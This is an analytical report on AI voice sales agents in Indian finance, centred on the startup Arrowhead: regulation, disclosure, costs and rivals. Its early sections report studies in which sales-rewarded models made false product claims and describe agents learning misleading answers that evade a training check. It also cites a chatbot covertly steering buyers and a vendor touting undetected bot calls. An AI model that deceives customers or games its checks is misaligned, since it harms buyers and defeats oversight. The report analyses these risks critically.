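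In one example, the untrained model's pitch for a watch case didn't mention the material. After rejection fine-tuning, the pitch advertised "high-quality materials". After text feedback, it described the case as made of soft, flexible silicone, which the product description never mentioned.

The experiment gives moderate evidence that rewarding sales alone makes a model somewhat more deceptive, and weak evidence about how much. The judge adds further doubt because it was asked whether a pitch encourages or plays down deceptive conduct, which isn't quite the same as whether each claim is true. Its verdicts matched those of human reviewers on 18 of the 20 pitches they checked.

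### From simulated buyers to real customers

El and Zou also showed 38 people pairs of pitches, one from the untrained Llama and one from the version trained with text feedback. The participants preferred the trained model's pitch in 520 of 925 choices (56.2%), close to the simulated result. This suggests that the persuasive gain was real, though the sample was small and nobody spent any money. The participants also had no way to discover a false claim, whereas a real customer can look up the product or return it.

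Simulated buyers also resist sales less than real ones do. Chen (2026), in *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away*, measured this using 2,790 conversations between an AI sales agent and customers of a Chinese matchmaking service. Chen gave a language model the start of each conversation and asked it to write the customer's next message. Among customers who ultimately didn't buy, 25% of the real messages resisted the sale, compared with 13.5% of the simulated ones. After a sales pitch, simulated customers were still considering the offer 75% of the time, compared with 45% for real ones. Telling the simulator it could lose interest barely helped.

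An agent trained on simulated customers would therefore learn that pressure works better than it does. Training on real sales would correct this, because pushy calls would lose customers. But it wouldn't correct false reassurance in the same way, because a customer who is falsely told that diabetes is covered has one less reason to hang up.

Real people are also bad at noticing when an AI steers them. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* had 2,012 people choose an e-book from a catalogue with a fifth of its books randomly marked as sponsored. With an ordinary search page that favoured sponsored books, 22% of people chose one. With a chatbot that was instructed to promote them but had no special sales training, 61% did, and fewer than one in four of those people noticed any bias. The same skill could steer a customer towards whichever insurance policy pays the insurer best,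 which could do more harm than picking the wrong book.

Javo's field results suggest otherwise. In the conversations that human auditors checked, Tannenbaum reports unsupported claims in 0.15% of Javo's messages and 0.56% of those from GPT-5.2, which had no sales training. Shoppers who were offered Javo returned 4.0% of orders, compared with 4.1% for shoppers with no agent, and complaints didn't rise. If these company figures are right, a model can learn to sell without becoming less honest, at least when its developer trains it on rules and filters its statements about prices and policies.

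Even low error rates add up over a long call. If each of an agent's 60 replies had a 0.15% chance of containing an unsupported claim, about 9% of calls would contain at least one. If the chance were 0.56%, 29% of calls would.

El and Zou used small models, which is less reassuring for phone sales than elsewhere because voice agents often use small models too. The difference in format matters more, because their models wrote a single paragraph about a gadget, while a voice agent selling insurance answers questions for 20 minutes and has many more chances to mislead a customer and to correct itself.

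### A policy with a waiting period

Suppose a customer asks whether a health policy covers her father's diabetes, and the policy pays for diabetes treatment only after three years of continuous cover. A lender could check the agent's answer by searching the transcript for the words "waiting period", comparing each claim with the policy document, or requiring the agent to state the length of the wait before it sends a payment link.

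| Agent's answer | Keyword search | Comparison with the policy | Required statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate: "Yes, after a three-year waiting period. Until then he would pay for diabetes treatment himself." | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Incomplete: "Yes, the policy covers diabetes." | Fail | Probably pass | Fail |
| False: "Yes, from the first day, with no waiting period." | Pass | Fail | Fail |

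The keyword search passes the false answer because it contains the right words. Comparing the agent's claims with the policy catches the false answer but can easily miss the incomplete one, since the policy does eventually cover diabetes. Checking for required statements catches both, but only on topics that someone put on the list. It also passes a call in which the agent states the three-year wait correctly and then, ten minutes later, assures the customer that her father is fully protected from today. A lender therefore needs to check for required statements and also compare the agent's claims with the policy.

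An automatic check can be useful even if it makes mistakes. Suppose 100 of 10,000 calls are misleading, and the software catches 80 of them while wrongly flagging 2% of the rest. Human reviewers can then find those 80 by listening to 278 calls instead of all 10,000.

Using the same check in training is riskier, because an agent that is rewarded for sales and penalised only for flagged answers can learn to give misleading answers that the check misses. A check that only compares claims with the policy would miss answers that mislead by leaving things out. A second check not used in training, or regular human review of unflagged calls, would help to catch these answers.

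### What would reveal the problem

Some of the damage appears only years after the call, so a lender running a randomised trial would have to keep following several measures:

- Cancellations in the first 30 days would catch customers who read the policy and found something they hadn't expected. They would miss the daughter in the example if she never read page 14.
- Renewals after a year would catch more. Outlook Money reports that IRDAI links mis-selling to customers letting their policies lapse. People also stop paying because they lose a job or find a cheaper policy, which is why the comparison with human sellers matters.
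- Rejected claims are the most direct evidence, particularly if the insurer records the reason and listens to the original sales call. In the example, this evidence might arrive two years after the sale, when the father goes into hospital.
- Complaints are too rare to be much use for a single agent. Life insurers received 15.72 complaints per 100,000 policies in the year to March 2025, according to Outlook Money. At that rate, an agent that sold 10,000 policies would cause one or two complaints, and a doubling to three could easily be chance.

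A developer could also change the reward by counting a sale only if the customer still has the policy after a year. This is the same idea as spreading a human seller's commission over the life of the policy. It would make training much slower, because a company that updates its agent every month would be training it on calls made by a year-old version. A practical compromise is to give provisional credit for sales that pass the transcript checks and withdraw it if the customer cancels or the insurer rejects a claim over something the agent should have explained.

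## What Indian rules require of an automated sales call

An AI call selling health insurance in India can fall under four sets of rules. The Telecom Regulatory Authority of India (TRAI) controls whom a company may call and from which number. The insurance regulator, IRDAI, controls who may sell a policy and what the buyer must receive. The Reserve Bank of India sets further requirements when the seller is a bank or a non-banking financial company (NBFC), and the Digital Personal Data Protection Act covers the customer's personal data and the call recording. Several of the strictest rules are final but have not taken effect.

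| Rules | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| TRAI's February 2025 amendments on commercial calls | In force |
| TRAI's September 2026 amendments | Final, probably in force since October |
| IRDAI's rules on selling and cancelling policies | In force |
| The Reserve Bank's directions on mis-selling | Final, start on 1 January 2027 |
| Main duties under the data protection Act | Start in May 2027, as notified |

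Suppose a bank has a voice agent call Asha, who has a savings account there, to sell her another company's health policy that would also cover her father. All four sets of rules apply to this call.

### Before the agent dials

The bank first needs a legal basis for calling Asha. TRAI's *Telecom Commercial Communications Customer Preference (Second Amendment) Regulations, 2025* allow promotional calls to people who haven't blocked that category of call in the Preference Register, India's do-not-disturb list. They also allow calls to people who have blocked it but gave the company explicit digital consent. If Asha has never registered a preference, the bank may call her without asking for consent first.

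A bank can infer a savings account customer's consent to service calls, such as a warning about a low balance, but TRAI (2025) explains that this consent ends when the contract does. Any promotional content makes the whole call promotional. If the agent rings about an expiring debit card and then mentions health cover, for example, the bank has made a promotional call. A plain reminder that a policy is due for renewal probably counts as a service call, but not if the agent also offers a larger policy.

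Asha might instead have asked about health cover on the bank's website. Business Standard's *Trai tightens spam curbs, brings A2P calls under regulatory framework* (2026) reports that the September amendments let a company call a person for seven days after an enquiry. The enquiry must be written or digital, and the company must keep a verifiable copy.

This time limit favours voice agents. If an advertising campaign brings in 10,000 enquiries in one day, ten human callers making 100 calls a day each will have called 6,000 of those people after a six-day week. A voice agent can call all 10,000 the same afternoon.

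Consents that customers gave their banks years ago remain valid under the September amendments only if the bank obtained them verifiably and registers them on the telecom operators' digital platform.

From January, the Reserve Bank's directions will probably make the first step harder for banks. TRAI's system lets a company call Asha until she objects, but the directions allow promotional communication only to customers who have explicitly agreed to receive it.

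The bank must then call from the right number. Promotional calls use numbers starting with 140, according to FreJun, a vendor of calling software. IANS's *TRAI tightens spam rules, mandates pre-declaration for robocalls* (2026) explains that financial firms make their service calls from the 1600 series, which is meant to help customers recognise genuine calls. A bank may be tempted to use a 1600 number for sales calls because people are more likely to trust it, but the 2025 amendments make the sender solely responsible for keeping promotional content off the service numbers. A bank that uses the official series gets some protection from apps such as Truecaller, which can't apply a blanket spam label to these numbers.

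Since 2025, companies, including banks, have also had to notify their telecom operator in writing before they use automatic diallers or robocalls, and state the purpose. The September amendments cover any call that software starts without a person dialling, and their definition includes "artificial voice technologies". The company must also declare the numbers it will use, and TRAI treats undeclared calls as spam.

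The sender probably makes this declaration to the telecom operator, so a customer like Asha wouldn't hear it. The draft, which the telecom company BSNL (2026) quotes in its comments to TRAI, requires the sender to declare its calls to the operator, and Business Standard describes the final version the same way. IANS reports that automated calls must "carry" the declaration, which could be misread as meaning that the customer hears it.

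The definition includes automatic dialling, so on its face it also covers a call centre where software dials and a human talks. A company could file much the same declaration whether a human or software does the talking, so even the operator may learn little from it.

The start date of the September amendments is slightly uncertain. Under the draft quoted in STPL (2026), another response to TRAI, they would take effect thirty days after official publication. If TRAI kept that delay and published promptly, the rules have applied since about the third week of October.

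Operators can charge up to 5 paise for each undeclared automated call, or at most Rs 5,000 (about $55) for 100,000 calls. That would hardly trouble a lender, but losing its phone lines would. Operators must suspend all the telecom resources of a sender that repeatedly breaks the rules, and once one operator has suspended or blacklisted a company, the others must stop its traffic within 24 hours. Mehta (2026), in *TRAI cracks down on spam calls*, reports 1.529 million complaints, action against more than 124,000 telecom resources, and 374 blacklisted entities.

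Those complaints don't include every annoyed customer. Asha has seven days to complain about a call, and she can complain about a registered company only if she had already recorded her preferences. If she has never heard of the preference register, she can't use this process to complain about her bank.

### What the agent may say

On 15 June, the Reserve Bank of India published ten sets of detailed directions on sales conduct (RBI, 2026), covering various kinds of banks, NBFCs and housing finance companies. The set for ordinary commercial banks, *Reserve Bank of India (Commercial Banks – Responsible Business Conduct) Second Amendment Directions, 2026*, would govern Asha's call if it took place in January. L&T Finance and other NBFCs will come under a separate set.

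The bank's sellers may normally phone only between 9 am and 7 pm, unless the customer has asked for another time. An AI agent's ability to work around the clock is therefore no advantage for unrequested sales calls, although it can still answer incoming calls outside those hours.

The definition of mis-selling includes a sale "without providing correct or complete information", so an agent can mis-sell without saying anything false. If Asha asks about her father's diabetes and the agent says the policy covers it but doesn't mention a three-year waiting period, the sale would seem to count as mis-selling. The definition also includes selling a product that doesn't suit the customer, even if she explicitly agreed to buy it. Unless the bank's policy treats a product as suitable for everyone, the bank has to compare the product's features with the customer's age, income, financial literacy and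 tolerance for risk.

A voice agent that never skips a question could be good at this, and software can block the payment link until the record is complete. Judging from a phone conversation how well somebody understands insurance is harder.

The directions also ban dark patterns, which are designs that trick people into choices they didn't intend to make. The Reserve Bank's examples include telling customers to hurry and suggesting that the rate on a pre-approved loan will soon rise. Most of the examples involve screens. But the definition covers "user experience interactions on any platform", and the entry on shaming customers into a purchase mentions audio, so a bank would be unwise to assume that a phone script is exempt. Banks must also test their interfaces with users and audit them for dark patterns, which for a voice agent would presumably mean reviewing calls.

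Another paragraph prohibits policies and practices that create incentives for mis-selling. The Reserve Bank was surely thinking of sales targets and commissions, but training an agent only on completed sales creates a similar incentive. A bank that pays its vendor by results should check which results trigger payment.

The insurance rules raise a more basic problem because they require the seller to be a certified employee, which software is not. A bank that sells insurers' policies usually does so as a corporate agent. IRDAI's 2015 regulations for corporate agents reserve the selling for a "specified person", an employee who has had the required training and passed an exam. The Reserve Bank's directions also require banks to ensure that their sellers hold whatever qualification the relevant regulator prescribes.

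A bank could argue that the agent is only a tool and that a certified employee remains responsible for the sale. That argument is stronger if the employee reviews the call before the policy is issued. Arrowhead says its agents have "fully" replaced manual calling of health insurance customers at one large institution, but doesn't explain in its announcement how the institution meets the rules on qualified sellers. The institution may be an insurer selling its own policies, in which case the wording for corporate agents wouldn't apply.

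### After the customer says yes

Asha's spoken "yes" can count as consent if the bank records it. The Reserve Bank accepts a digitally recorded confirmation, a one-time password or a signed declaration. But when the bank asks for her consent, it must draw her attention to the main features, costs, risks and exit terms. If she consents through a payment link, she must not be able to agree without going through the terms, and the default answer must be "no".

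The bank has to keep the consent and related records until a year after the contract ends. If Asha renews the policy for ten years, the bank has to store them for about eleven. The recording is useful to both sides, since it can show whether the agent mentioned the waiting period.

The buyer must also receive a customer information sheet, IRDAI's standard summary of a health policy, which lists exclusions and waiting periods that the agent may have left out. If she returns the policy within the 30-day free-look period, the insurer can deduct the cost of cover so far, any medical tests and stamp duty from her refund.

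A finding of mis-selling is worth more to Asha because the bank must then refund everything she paid and cover her losses under its compensation policy. But customers have only 30 days from receiving the signed terms to complain to the bank, unless another regulator has set a different limit. If Asha learns about the waiting period when her father goes into hospital two years later, she may be too late for this refund and have to take the rejected claim to the insurance ombudsman instead.

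The directions partly make up for this by requiring banks to check, within 30 days of a sale, whether customers understood what they bought. A bank can phone a random sample, but the callers must come from a department that doesn't sell. It must report on the findings every six months. If banks separated these results by type of seller, they could directly compare how well AI and human callers explain policies.

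The Digital Personal Data Protection Act, passed in 2023, adds rules on what happens to the recording. The government issued the detailed rules in November 2025 and set up the regulator immediately, but gave companies 18 months to prepare for the main duties. Until May 2027, older and looser data rules apply.

The Act requires consent to be specific to a purpose and lets a company use only the data it needs for that purpose. This could matter a great deal to Arrowhead, which asks new clients for recordings of their calls. A customer who lets her bank record a conversation about insurance hasn't obviously agreed to let a vendor train a model on her voice and her father's medical history. The bank may first need to get separate consent or remove anything that identifies her.

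### Who pays when a call goes wrong

The financial firm is liable first under nearly all of these rules. TRAI holds the sender responsible for its phone numbers, and the Reserve Bank makes the bank pay the refund. Under the data protection Act, the company that decides why and how to use the data is responsible for what its processors do with it, regardless of their contract. Failing to take reasonable security measures can bring a penalty of up to Rs 250 crore (2.5 billion rupees, or about $28 million).

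The vendor's legal position depends partly on whether it counts as a direct selling agent. The Reserve Bank defines this as any outside entity that a bank engages to sell, market or promote products, or to influence customers to buy them, whatever the contract calls it. Arrowhead's description of its work fits this definition well, since it says its agents conduct whole sales conversations. A bank could argue that it is renting software and doing the selling itself, but that would be harder to maintain if it paid Arrowhead per result.

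If the definition does apply, two consequences follow:

- The bank must vet Arrowhead, inspect or audit its work, obtain its written agreement to a code of conduct, and put penalties for breaches in the contract.
- The bank must name Arrowhead on its website, with the period of engagement and the products involved, and correct the list within seven days of a change. Outsiders could then check some of the client names that Arrowhead has published, and see which clients had left.

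The directions define a selling agent's "sub-agent", the one who talks to customers, as an individual, so the term doesn't cover a voice agent. This probably isn't much of a loophole, because the conduct rules also bind the selling agent itself, and the bank's duty to refund doesn't depend on who or what made the sale.

A bank that pays refunds can try to recover the money from its vendor, but a small startup may not have it. If an agent gave the same incomplete answer to 10,000 buyers of a Rs 20,000 policy, refunds would come to Rs 20 crore (200 million rupees), about three-quarters of Arrowhead's seed round. Banks therefore have good reason to check the agent's script themselves rather than rely on a promise of compensation.

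### Whether the agent has to say it is an AI

Arrowhead's announcement, as published by StartupTalky, promotes calls of up to 20 minutes "without customers realising they are speaking to a bot" and, in the next sentence, describes the conversations as "compliant". The announcement doesn't specify which rules they comply with or what the agent replies when a customer asks whether it is human.

No Indian rule seems to explicitly require an AI sales caller to identify itself as AI. The declaration TRAI requires goes to the operator rather than the person called. The Reserve Bank's directions for commercial banks regulate calling hours, consent and false promises, but none of their operative paragraphs mentions AI callers. The data protection Act requires a notice about the data and its purpose, but the notice doesn't have to include what kind of caller is collecting the data.

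Some broader rules against deception come close to addressing whether the voice is human. TRAI's 2025 amendments treat a call made "to deceive the recipient" as spam, but TRAI presumably had fraudsters in mind, and an agent that sells a real policy for a real insurer doesn't fit that description well. The Reserve Bank forbids sellers to mislead customers into a purchase and forbids selling agents to mislead customers about the name of the agents' business. Both Reserve Bank rules are more about the product and the company than about whether the voice is human.

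The government's February 2026 amendments to the IT Rules probably do not cover a bank's live phone call, because they target deepfakes on online platforms. They require online services that help people create realistic synthetic media to label it, with a spoken notice at the start of audio.

A bank is in a much weaker legal position if its agent denies being a machine than if the agent never brings it up. If a customer asks "Am I talking to a real person?" and the agent says yes, it has made a false statement during a sale, and the recording proves it. Even a bank that reads the rules as permitting silence should make sure its agent answers this question truthfully.

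Official advice goes further than the binding rules. In August 2025, a committee appointed by the Reserve Bank published FREE-AI, a report on responsible AI in finance. It recommended that people know when they are dealing with AI and that financial firms adopt board-approved consumer protection policies covering transparency and ways to complain. India's AI governance guidelines of November 2025 extended the committee's seven principles to the whole economy. The guidelines favour existing laws and voluntary measures over a new AI law, so a company can ignore the advice without breaking a rule.

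The Reserve Bank's directions on mis-selling don't mention AI callers, although it issued them ten months after the committee reported. It may plan to cover the subject in separate rules on AI, or may consider it less urgent than wrong information.

TRAI has started to address AI more directly, but mainly for telecom companies. TRAI (2026) released draft guidelines on 30 October for the responsible use of AI in telecom networks and services. Three days later it issued rules that let telecom companies use AI agents in their complaint centres, with appropriate human oversight (IANS, *TRAI revamps telecom complaint redressal system with enhanced customer support, stricter oversight*, 2026). Those centres answer people who have chosen to call, so the rules don't specify what an AI should say when it calls someone uninvited.

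### Europe, the United States and Malaysia

The European Union has the clearest disclosure duty. Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of its AI Act has required developers to design AI systems that interact directly with people so that those people learn they are dealing with an AI by the start of the interaction. The duty does not apply when this would be obvious to a reasonably observant person, but a developer that advertises how rarely customers notice they are talking to an AI would find it hard to use that exception.

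The Act makes the system's developer responsible for this duty, so in Europe Arrowhead couldn't leave compliance to its clients. The Act doesn't apply to a call between an Indian bank and an Indian customer.

American federal law relies more on consent. In February 2024, the Federal Communications Commission ruled that AI-generated voices count as artificial voices under a 1991 law on robocalls. A company generally needs the customer's written consent before making a sales call with one, and the call has to identify the business and offer a way to opt out. The ruling doesn't require companies to disclose that the voice is AI-generated, though the commission proposed requiring this later that year.

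The American rule is stricter than India's in that people can sue for $500 per illegal call, or up to $1,500 if the violation was deliberate. At $500 each, 6,000 illegal calls would cost as much as Arrowhead raised in its seed round. An Indian customer who gets an unwanted call can complain to her operator, but the telecom rules give her no comparable payment.

In Malaysia, where Arrowhead also has clients, customers can tell a company in writing to stop using their data for direct marketing. Since 2025, vendors that process data for others have had their own legal duty to keep it secure, so Arrowhead would be directly responsible to some extent. Malaysia's 2024 guidelines on AI ethics encourage transparency but are voluntary.

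### The case for telling customers, and the case against

The simplest argument for disclosure is that many customers care whether they are talking to a bot. In the 2019 loan renewal experiment, purchases fell by about 80% when the bot said it was a bot. People may be wrong to care that much, but a fact that changes so many decisions is hard to dismiss as unimportant. Later studies found smaller effects, which weakens this argument but also means that companies lose fewer sales by disclosing.

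Customers also interpret a call based on what they know about the caller. Asha may take warmth in a human voice as a sign of sincerity, or stay on the line because she doesn't want to be rude to someone doing a tiring job. Neither response makes sense when the caller is software. If she knows it is, she can hang up without guilt or ask for a person before she discusses her father's health.

The opposing argument is that she mainly needs correct information and a free choice. Hearing "I'm an AI assistant" doesn't inform her about the waiting period, and a human seller who leaves it out harms her as much as an AI agent that does. She is worse off if the label makes her hang up on an accurate agent and she later buys from a careless human. Some customers in the 2019 experiment may also have lost money by reacting to the label.

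This is a good reason for regulators to put accuracy first, as the Reserve Bank has done. It's a weaker reason to leave out disclosure, since an agent that answers correctly can also identify itself in one short sentence. Disclosure is also far easier to check. A bank can search every recording for the opening sentence, but to decide whether a 20-minute explanation was complete, it has to compare the explanation carefully with the policy.

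The accuracy argument would be stronger if customers could judge accuracy during the call, but Asha can't see page 14 while the agent is talking. Her best protection may be to distrust a smooth answer and read the document before paying. Knowing that she is talking to software built to sell might prompt her to do that, or it might make no difference, since people distrust human insurance sellers too.

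Competition makes voluntary disclosure unlikely, even among companies that approve of it. If one lender's agent says it is an AI and loses 11% of its sales, a rival whose agent doesn't say so can win some of those customers. A rule for everyone would remove most of that disadvantage, though human callers would benefit slightly. TRAI could add such a rule with a small change to its September amendments, requiring companies to tell the customer on the call what they already declare to their operator.

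## The market Stellaris is betting on and Arrowhead's rivals

Stellaris expects Indian banks, lenders and insurers to spend far more on voice agents than they do now. Vardhan Dharnidharka, the Stellaris principal who led the investment, put the potential market at $3 billion and estimated that vendors had captured less than $50 million of it. He was particularly struck by how fast financial institutions were adopting the technology on orders from their senior leaders. According to Outlook Business, investors also cited higher conversion rates, savings on human call centres and the agents' compliance controls. MergerLinks' *Stellaris Venture Partners led a $3m seed round in Arrowhead* has the fullest version of Dharnidharka's statement.

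Stellaris closed its third fund at $300 million in November 2024 and planned to back 25 to 30 startups from it, with cheques of up to $10 million, as Inc42's *Stellaris’ Alok Goyal On How SaaS Bets Are Evolving* reports. It was moving from general business software towards software for single industries, and was interested in companies that turn services into AI products. Arrowhead fits both parts of this strategy, since it sells mainly to one sector and uses AI to do the work of a call centre.

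In a 2026 interview, Goyal, a partner at Stellaris, said that he prefers specialised AI applications to foundation models (large general-purpose models), that cheques range from $1 million to $10 million, and that he expects startups to change course. The preference for applications makes sense for a fund of this size. Sarvam AI, which develops Indian language and speech models, raised $234 million, equivalent to more than three-quarters of Stellaris's fund. Arrowhead has already changed course once, moving from checking human sales calls to making calls itself.

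Market size matters to a venture fund because most startups return little and a few have to make up for the rest. If Stellaris still owned 15% of Arrowhead when it sold its shares, Arrowhead would have to be worth $2 billion for that stake to return the whole fund. At a valuation of ten times yearly revenue, that would take sales of $200 million a year. Those sales would be about 7% of a $3 billion market but 40% of a $500 million one.

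The investment could still pay off if Dharnidharka's estimate were ten times too high. With $15 million in revenue and the same multiple, the 15% stake would be worth $22.5 million, more than seven times the seed round.

### What a minute of calling costs

Dharnidharka did not say how the $3 billion figure was calculated. A rough check is to estimate how much the financial sector might spend on human callers, starting with the cost of one minute of conversation.

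A full-time caller might spend 5,000 minutes a month talking to customers, or 200 minutes on each of 25 working days. Dialling, waiting, paperwork and breaks take up the rest. If the caller costs the employer Rs 30,000 a month (about $330), including pay, supervision, a desk and software, each minute of conversation costs Rs 6. Both the talking time and the monthly cost are assumptions. With the same talking time, a minute would cost Rs 4 if the monthly cost were Rs 20,000, and Rs 9 if it were Rs 45,000.

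Several vendors publish prices for AI minutes. Bolna charges 6 cents a minute, or about 4.2 cents for customers who buy 12,000 minutes, plus a platform fee of 2 cents. Smallest AI's *Smallest Voice AI* offers 16,667 minutes a month for $1,999. An agent on AWS Marketplace that speaks English and Hindi costs 5 cents a minute. The table converts these prices at Rs 92 to the dollar, the rate Bolna uses.

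| Caller | Cost per minute of conversation |
|---|---|
| Human, on the assumptions above | Rs 6.0 |
| English and Hindi agent on AWS Marketplace | Rs 4.6 |
| Bolna, 12,000 minutes | Rs 5.7 |
| Bolna, standard rate | Rs 7.4 |
| Smallest AI | Rs 11.0 |

Bolna charges for the phone line separately, but a human caller needs one too, so the human figure leaves it out as well.

At these prices, an AI agent costs about as much per minute as a human one in India. Javo, the text-chat sales agent, by contrast, cost far less than the human staff it competed against. Gupta's remark that Indian labour "seemed" cheap is only partly fair, because the labour is cheap, even though hiring and staff turnover add costs that a monthly figure can leave out.

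Large lenders can presumably negotiate much lower rates. Verma, who writes for the phone services company Acefone, reports in *AI Voice Agent Pricing in India* that vendors quote Re 1 or Rs 3 a minute. He warns that the final invoice is often higher because of charges nobody pointed out.

### Rebuilding the $3 billion

$3 billion a year would pay for about 770,000 human callers at Rs 30,000 a month each. Reuters reported in October 2025 that about 1.65 million people worked in India's business process management industry, which covers call centres, payroll and data handling for other companies. That total may leave out the many people who sell loans or chase payments as direct employees of a bank or a small collection agency. Even so, 770,000 callers for finance alone seems high.

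Those callers would talk to customers for about 46 billion minutes a year. If 300 million Indians were worth calling, each would spend two and a half hours a year on the phone with banks, lenders and insurers. That is hard to believe for sales and debt collection alone, but more plausible if Dharnidharka included support calls, which the phrase "voice AI for the financial sector" could cover.

The estimate also depends heavily on the price of a minute. If AI agents took over all 46 billion minutes, their vendors would earn:

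| Price per minute | Yearly revenue of all vendors |
|---|---|
| Rs 6 | $3 billion |
| Rs 3 | $1.5 billion |
| Rs 2 | $1 billion |
| Re 1 | $500 million |

*The Rise of Voice AI*, by the research consultancy Aranca, describes providers competing to offer lower per-minute rates. Lower rates would benefit lenders, but they would also shrink the market, as measured by vendors' revenue, unless people talk for longer. At Rs 2 a minute, vendors would need three times as many minutes to reach $3 billion, or seven and a half hours a year for each of those 300 million customers. Cheaper calls do lead to more calls, as they did for Arrowhead's renewals client, but probably not to that many.

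Global estimates also make $3 billion look high. Fortune (2026) puts the whole call centre AI market at roughly $3 billion today and projects $13.5 billion by 2034. Indian finance would have to make up 22% of that projected total to reach $3 billion by then. Such projections are often little more than guesses, though, and Dharnidharka didn't set a date.

The $50 million is easier to believe, at least for January. SquadStack says it makes more than five million AI calls a day. If customers answered 40% of them and talked for a minute on average, SquadStack would earn about $20 million a year at Rs 3 a minute and 300 days a year. SquadStack also works outside finance, so the total could have been below $50 million in January, but it has probably grown since.

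Vendors could avoid falling per-minute prices by charging for results. A lender might pay Rs 500 for a completed loan application even if the call cost the vendor Rs 10. The market would then depend on how many extra sales the agents produce, so the weak evidence for Arrowhead's 45% figure matters to its investors as well as its customers.

### From cost per minute to cost per sale

Suppose conversations last four minutes on average and human callers sell to five of every 100 people they talk to. Each sale then takes 80 minutes of conversation, which costs Rs 480. An AI agent's cost per sale depends on both its price and its conversion rate:

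| Caller | Cost per minute | Sales per 100 conversations | Cost per sale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | Rs 6 | 5 | Rs 480 |
| AI, same rate of sales at Smallest AI's price | Rs 11 | 5 | Rs 880 |
| AI, 45% more sales | Rs 6 | 7.25 | Rs 331 |
| AI, same rate of sales at a low price | Rs 2 | 5 | Rs 160 |
| AI, 80% fewer sales at a low price | Rs 2 | 1 | Rs 800 |

The last row uses the fall in purchases that followed disclosure in the 2019 loan renewal experiment. If an agent loses that many sales, costing a third as much per minute doesn't make up for the lost sales.

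A lender also has to consider the profit on sales it loses or gains. SquadStack estimates in *Outcome-based pricing for Voice AI Sales Agents* that cutting calling costs by 60% is worth about 2% of a lender's revenue, while raising conversion by 10 to 15% is worth 10 to 15% of revenue. By these figures, the lender spends only about 3% of its revenue on calls.

The comparison overstates the value of higher conversion, because the lender keeps all of a saved rupee as profit but only part of a rupee of extra revenue. It has to borrow the money it lends, and some borrowers default. If it keeps a fifth of the extra revenue as profit, a 10 to 15% lift is worth 2 to 3% of revenue, about the same as the cost saving. By the same calculation, a cheap agent that cuts calling costs by 60% but loses 10% of sales leaves the lender no better off.

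Long conversations could make a sale much more expensive, but they seem to be rare. DialNexa (2026), another Indian vendor, analysed more than a million AI-assisted calls and found just over 120 that lasted longer than 20 minutes, or roughly one in 8,000. Some of its calls were for simpler tasks, such as checking whether people would attend an event, so Arrowhead's calls are probably longer on average. Still, the 20-minute sales call in Arrowhead's publicity is unlikely to be typical.

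### What the rivals build and how they charge

Arrowhead's rivals range from makers of developer toolkits to companies that run a client's whole sales campaign. Their descriptions of their own products are as self-interested as Arrowhead's.

| Company | What it offers | How it charges |
|---|---|---|
| Arrowhead | Finished agents for long financial calls, with its own orchestration layer, small language model and speech synthesis | Per connected minute, or for some results |
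| SquadStack | Finished sales agents with in-house models for nine languages, plus lead scoring and human quality checks | Per connected minute plus a fee per result |
| Bolna | Tools for companies to build their own agents, with a choice of outside models | Per minute, at published rates |
| Smallest AI | Its own speech recognition, speech synthesis and small language model, sold separately or as complete agents | Monthly plans and usage fees, at published rates |

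SquadStack is probably Arrowhead's closest rival in sales. It lets the client define a successful outcome and counts outcomes from the client's own records, so the number is hard to dispute. Its chief executive, Apurv Agrawal, says "two rupees a minute is a trap" because it rewards vendors for stretching calls and skipping quality checks. That criticism is fair, but a success fee brings back the problem of sales commissions. A contract could withhold part of the fee until the free-look period ends.

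SquadStack claims that 93% of its trials succeed, compared with Arrowhead's 100%. It also says its agents converted 20% more customers than humans did for IndiaMART, an online marketplace, at 15% lower cost. That small saving is consistent with human and AI minutes costing about the same, although SquadStack also claims 60% lower renewal costs at an insurer. Its testimonials need careful reading, since in one a university official praises connectivity that "double[d] from 30 to 40%", which is a rise of only a third.

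Bolna threatens Arrowhead with a cheaper product. A lender with a few good engineers can use Bolna's tools to build an agent that reminds borrowers of a due date, and pay only for usage. Customers can also use their own accounts with model suppliers. An agent that can explain a health policy and handle objections takes much more work to build, so Arrowhead's best defence is to be clearly better at difficult calls.

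Smallest AI sells each of its models separately, so it could supply companies like Arrowhead as well as compete with them. Gnani.ai also develops its own speech technology and sells voice agents to large companies. Its chief executive, Ganesh Gopalan, argued in an interview with Business Today (2026) that latency, cost and reliability decide which products survive, much more than demonstrations do. Gnani.ai has no published per-minute rate that can be compared with Bolna's.

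Kissht uses both Arrowhead and RevRag AI, which also sells chat and in-app agents. If other lenders also split their calls between vendors, they can compare results and bargain over prices. That would make the revenue from Arrowhead's more than 50 customers less secure.

### The $3 million beside other rounds

Arrowhead's round was ordinary for a young Indian company in this business and small next to the rounds of its American and British counterparts:

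| Company | Amount raised | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Arrowhead | $3 million seed, January 2026 | Sales and other calls for financial firms |
| Karta AI | $3 million seed, October 2026 | Incoming calls for financial firms |
| Desible.ai | Rs 32 crore (about $3.5 million) | Renewal, claims and identity-check calls for insurers |
| Bland | $50 million, 2026 | Voice agents for large companies |
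| Giga | $61 million, November 2025 | Customer support calls |
| PolyAI | $86 million, December 2025 | Voice agents for companies such as FedEx and Marriott |
| Sarvam AI | $234 million | Indian language and speech models |

Karta AI is the best comparison because it is also in Bengaluru and also raised $3 million for voice agents in the same sector. The journalist Vardhan reports that Karta started in 2024, handles about two million conversations a month and claims to have roughly halved the cost of a query at one home-loan company. It chose to handle incoming calls, where customers may ask for several things at once. Arrowhead now takes incoming calls for Kissht, so the two already overlap.

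Desible.ai competes with Arrowhead in insurance renewals, one of the most believable uses for Arrowhead's product. Prime Venture Partners led Desible.ai's funding round, according to TrustList's *Desible.ai raises ₹32 crore to put voice agents in Indian insurers*.

Fortune (2025) reported that Giga serves the food delivery company DoorDash and wanted to expand among the 100 largest American companies. Support staff cost far more in the US than in India, so a vendor there can charge more per minute and still save its client money, which justifies larger funding rounds. Indian engineers also cost less. At an average of Rs 30 lakh (3 million rupees) a year each, Arrowhead's Rs 27 crore would pay 45 of them for two years.

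The gap still matters if a richer rival turns to India. Bland's lead investor said that owning its models sets Bland apart, and Arrowhead now makes a similar claim about itself. PolyAI was valued at $750 million in its December round and could afford to lose money on Indian customers for years. Arrowhead's knowledge of Indian languages, lenders' software and local rules protects it, and the low prices may also help by making India less attractive to rivals.

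### How far adoption has gone

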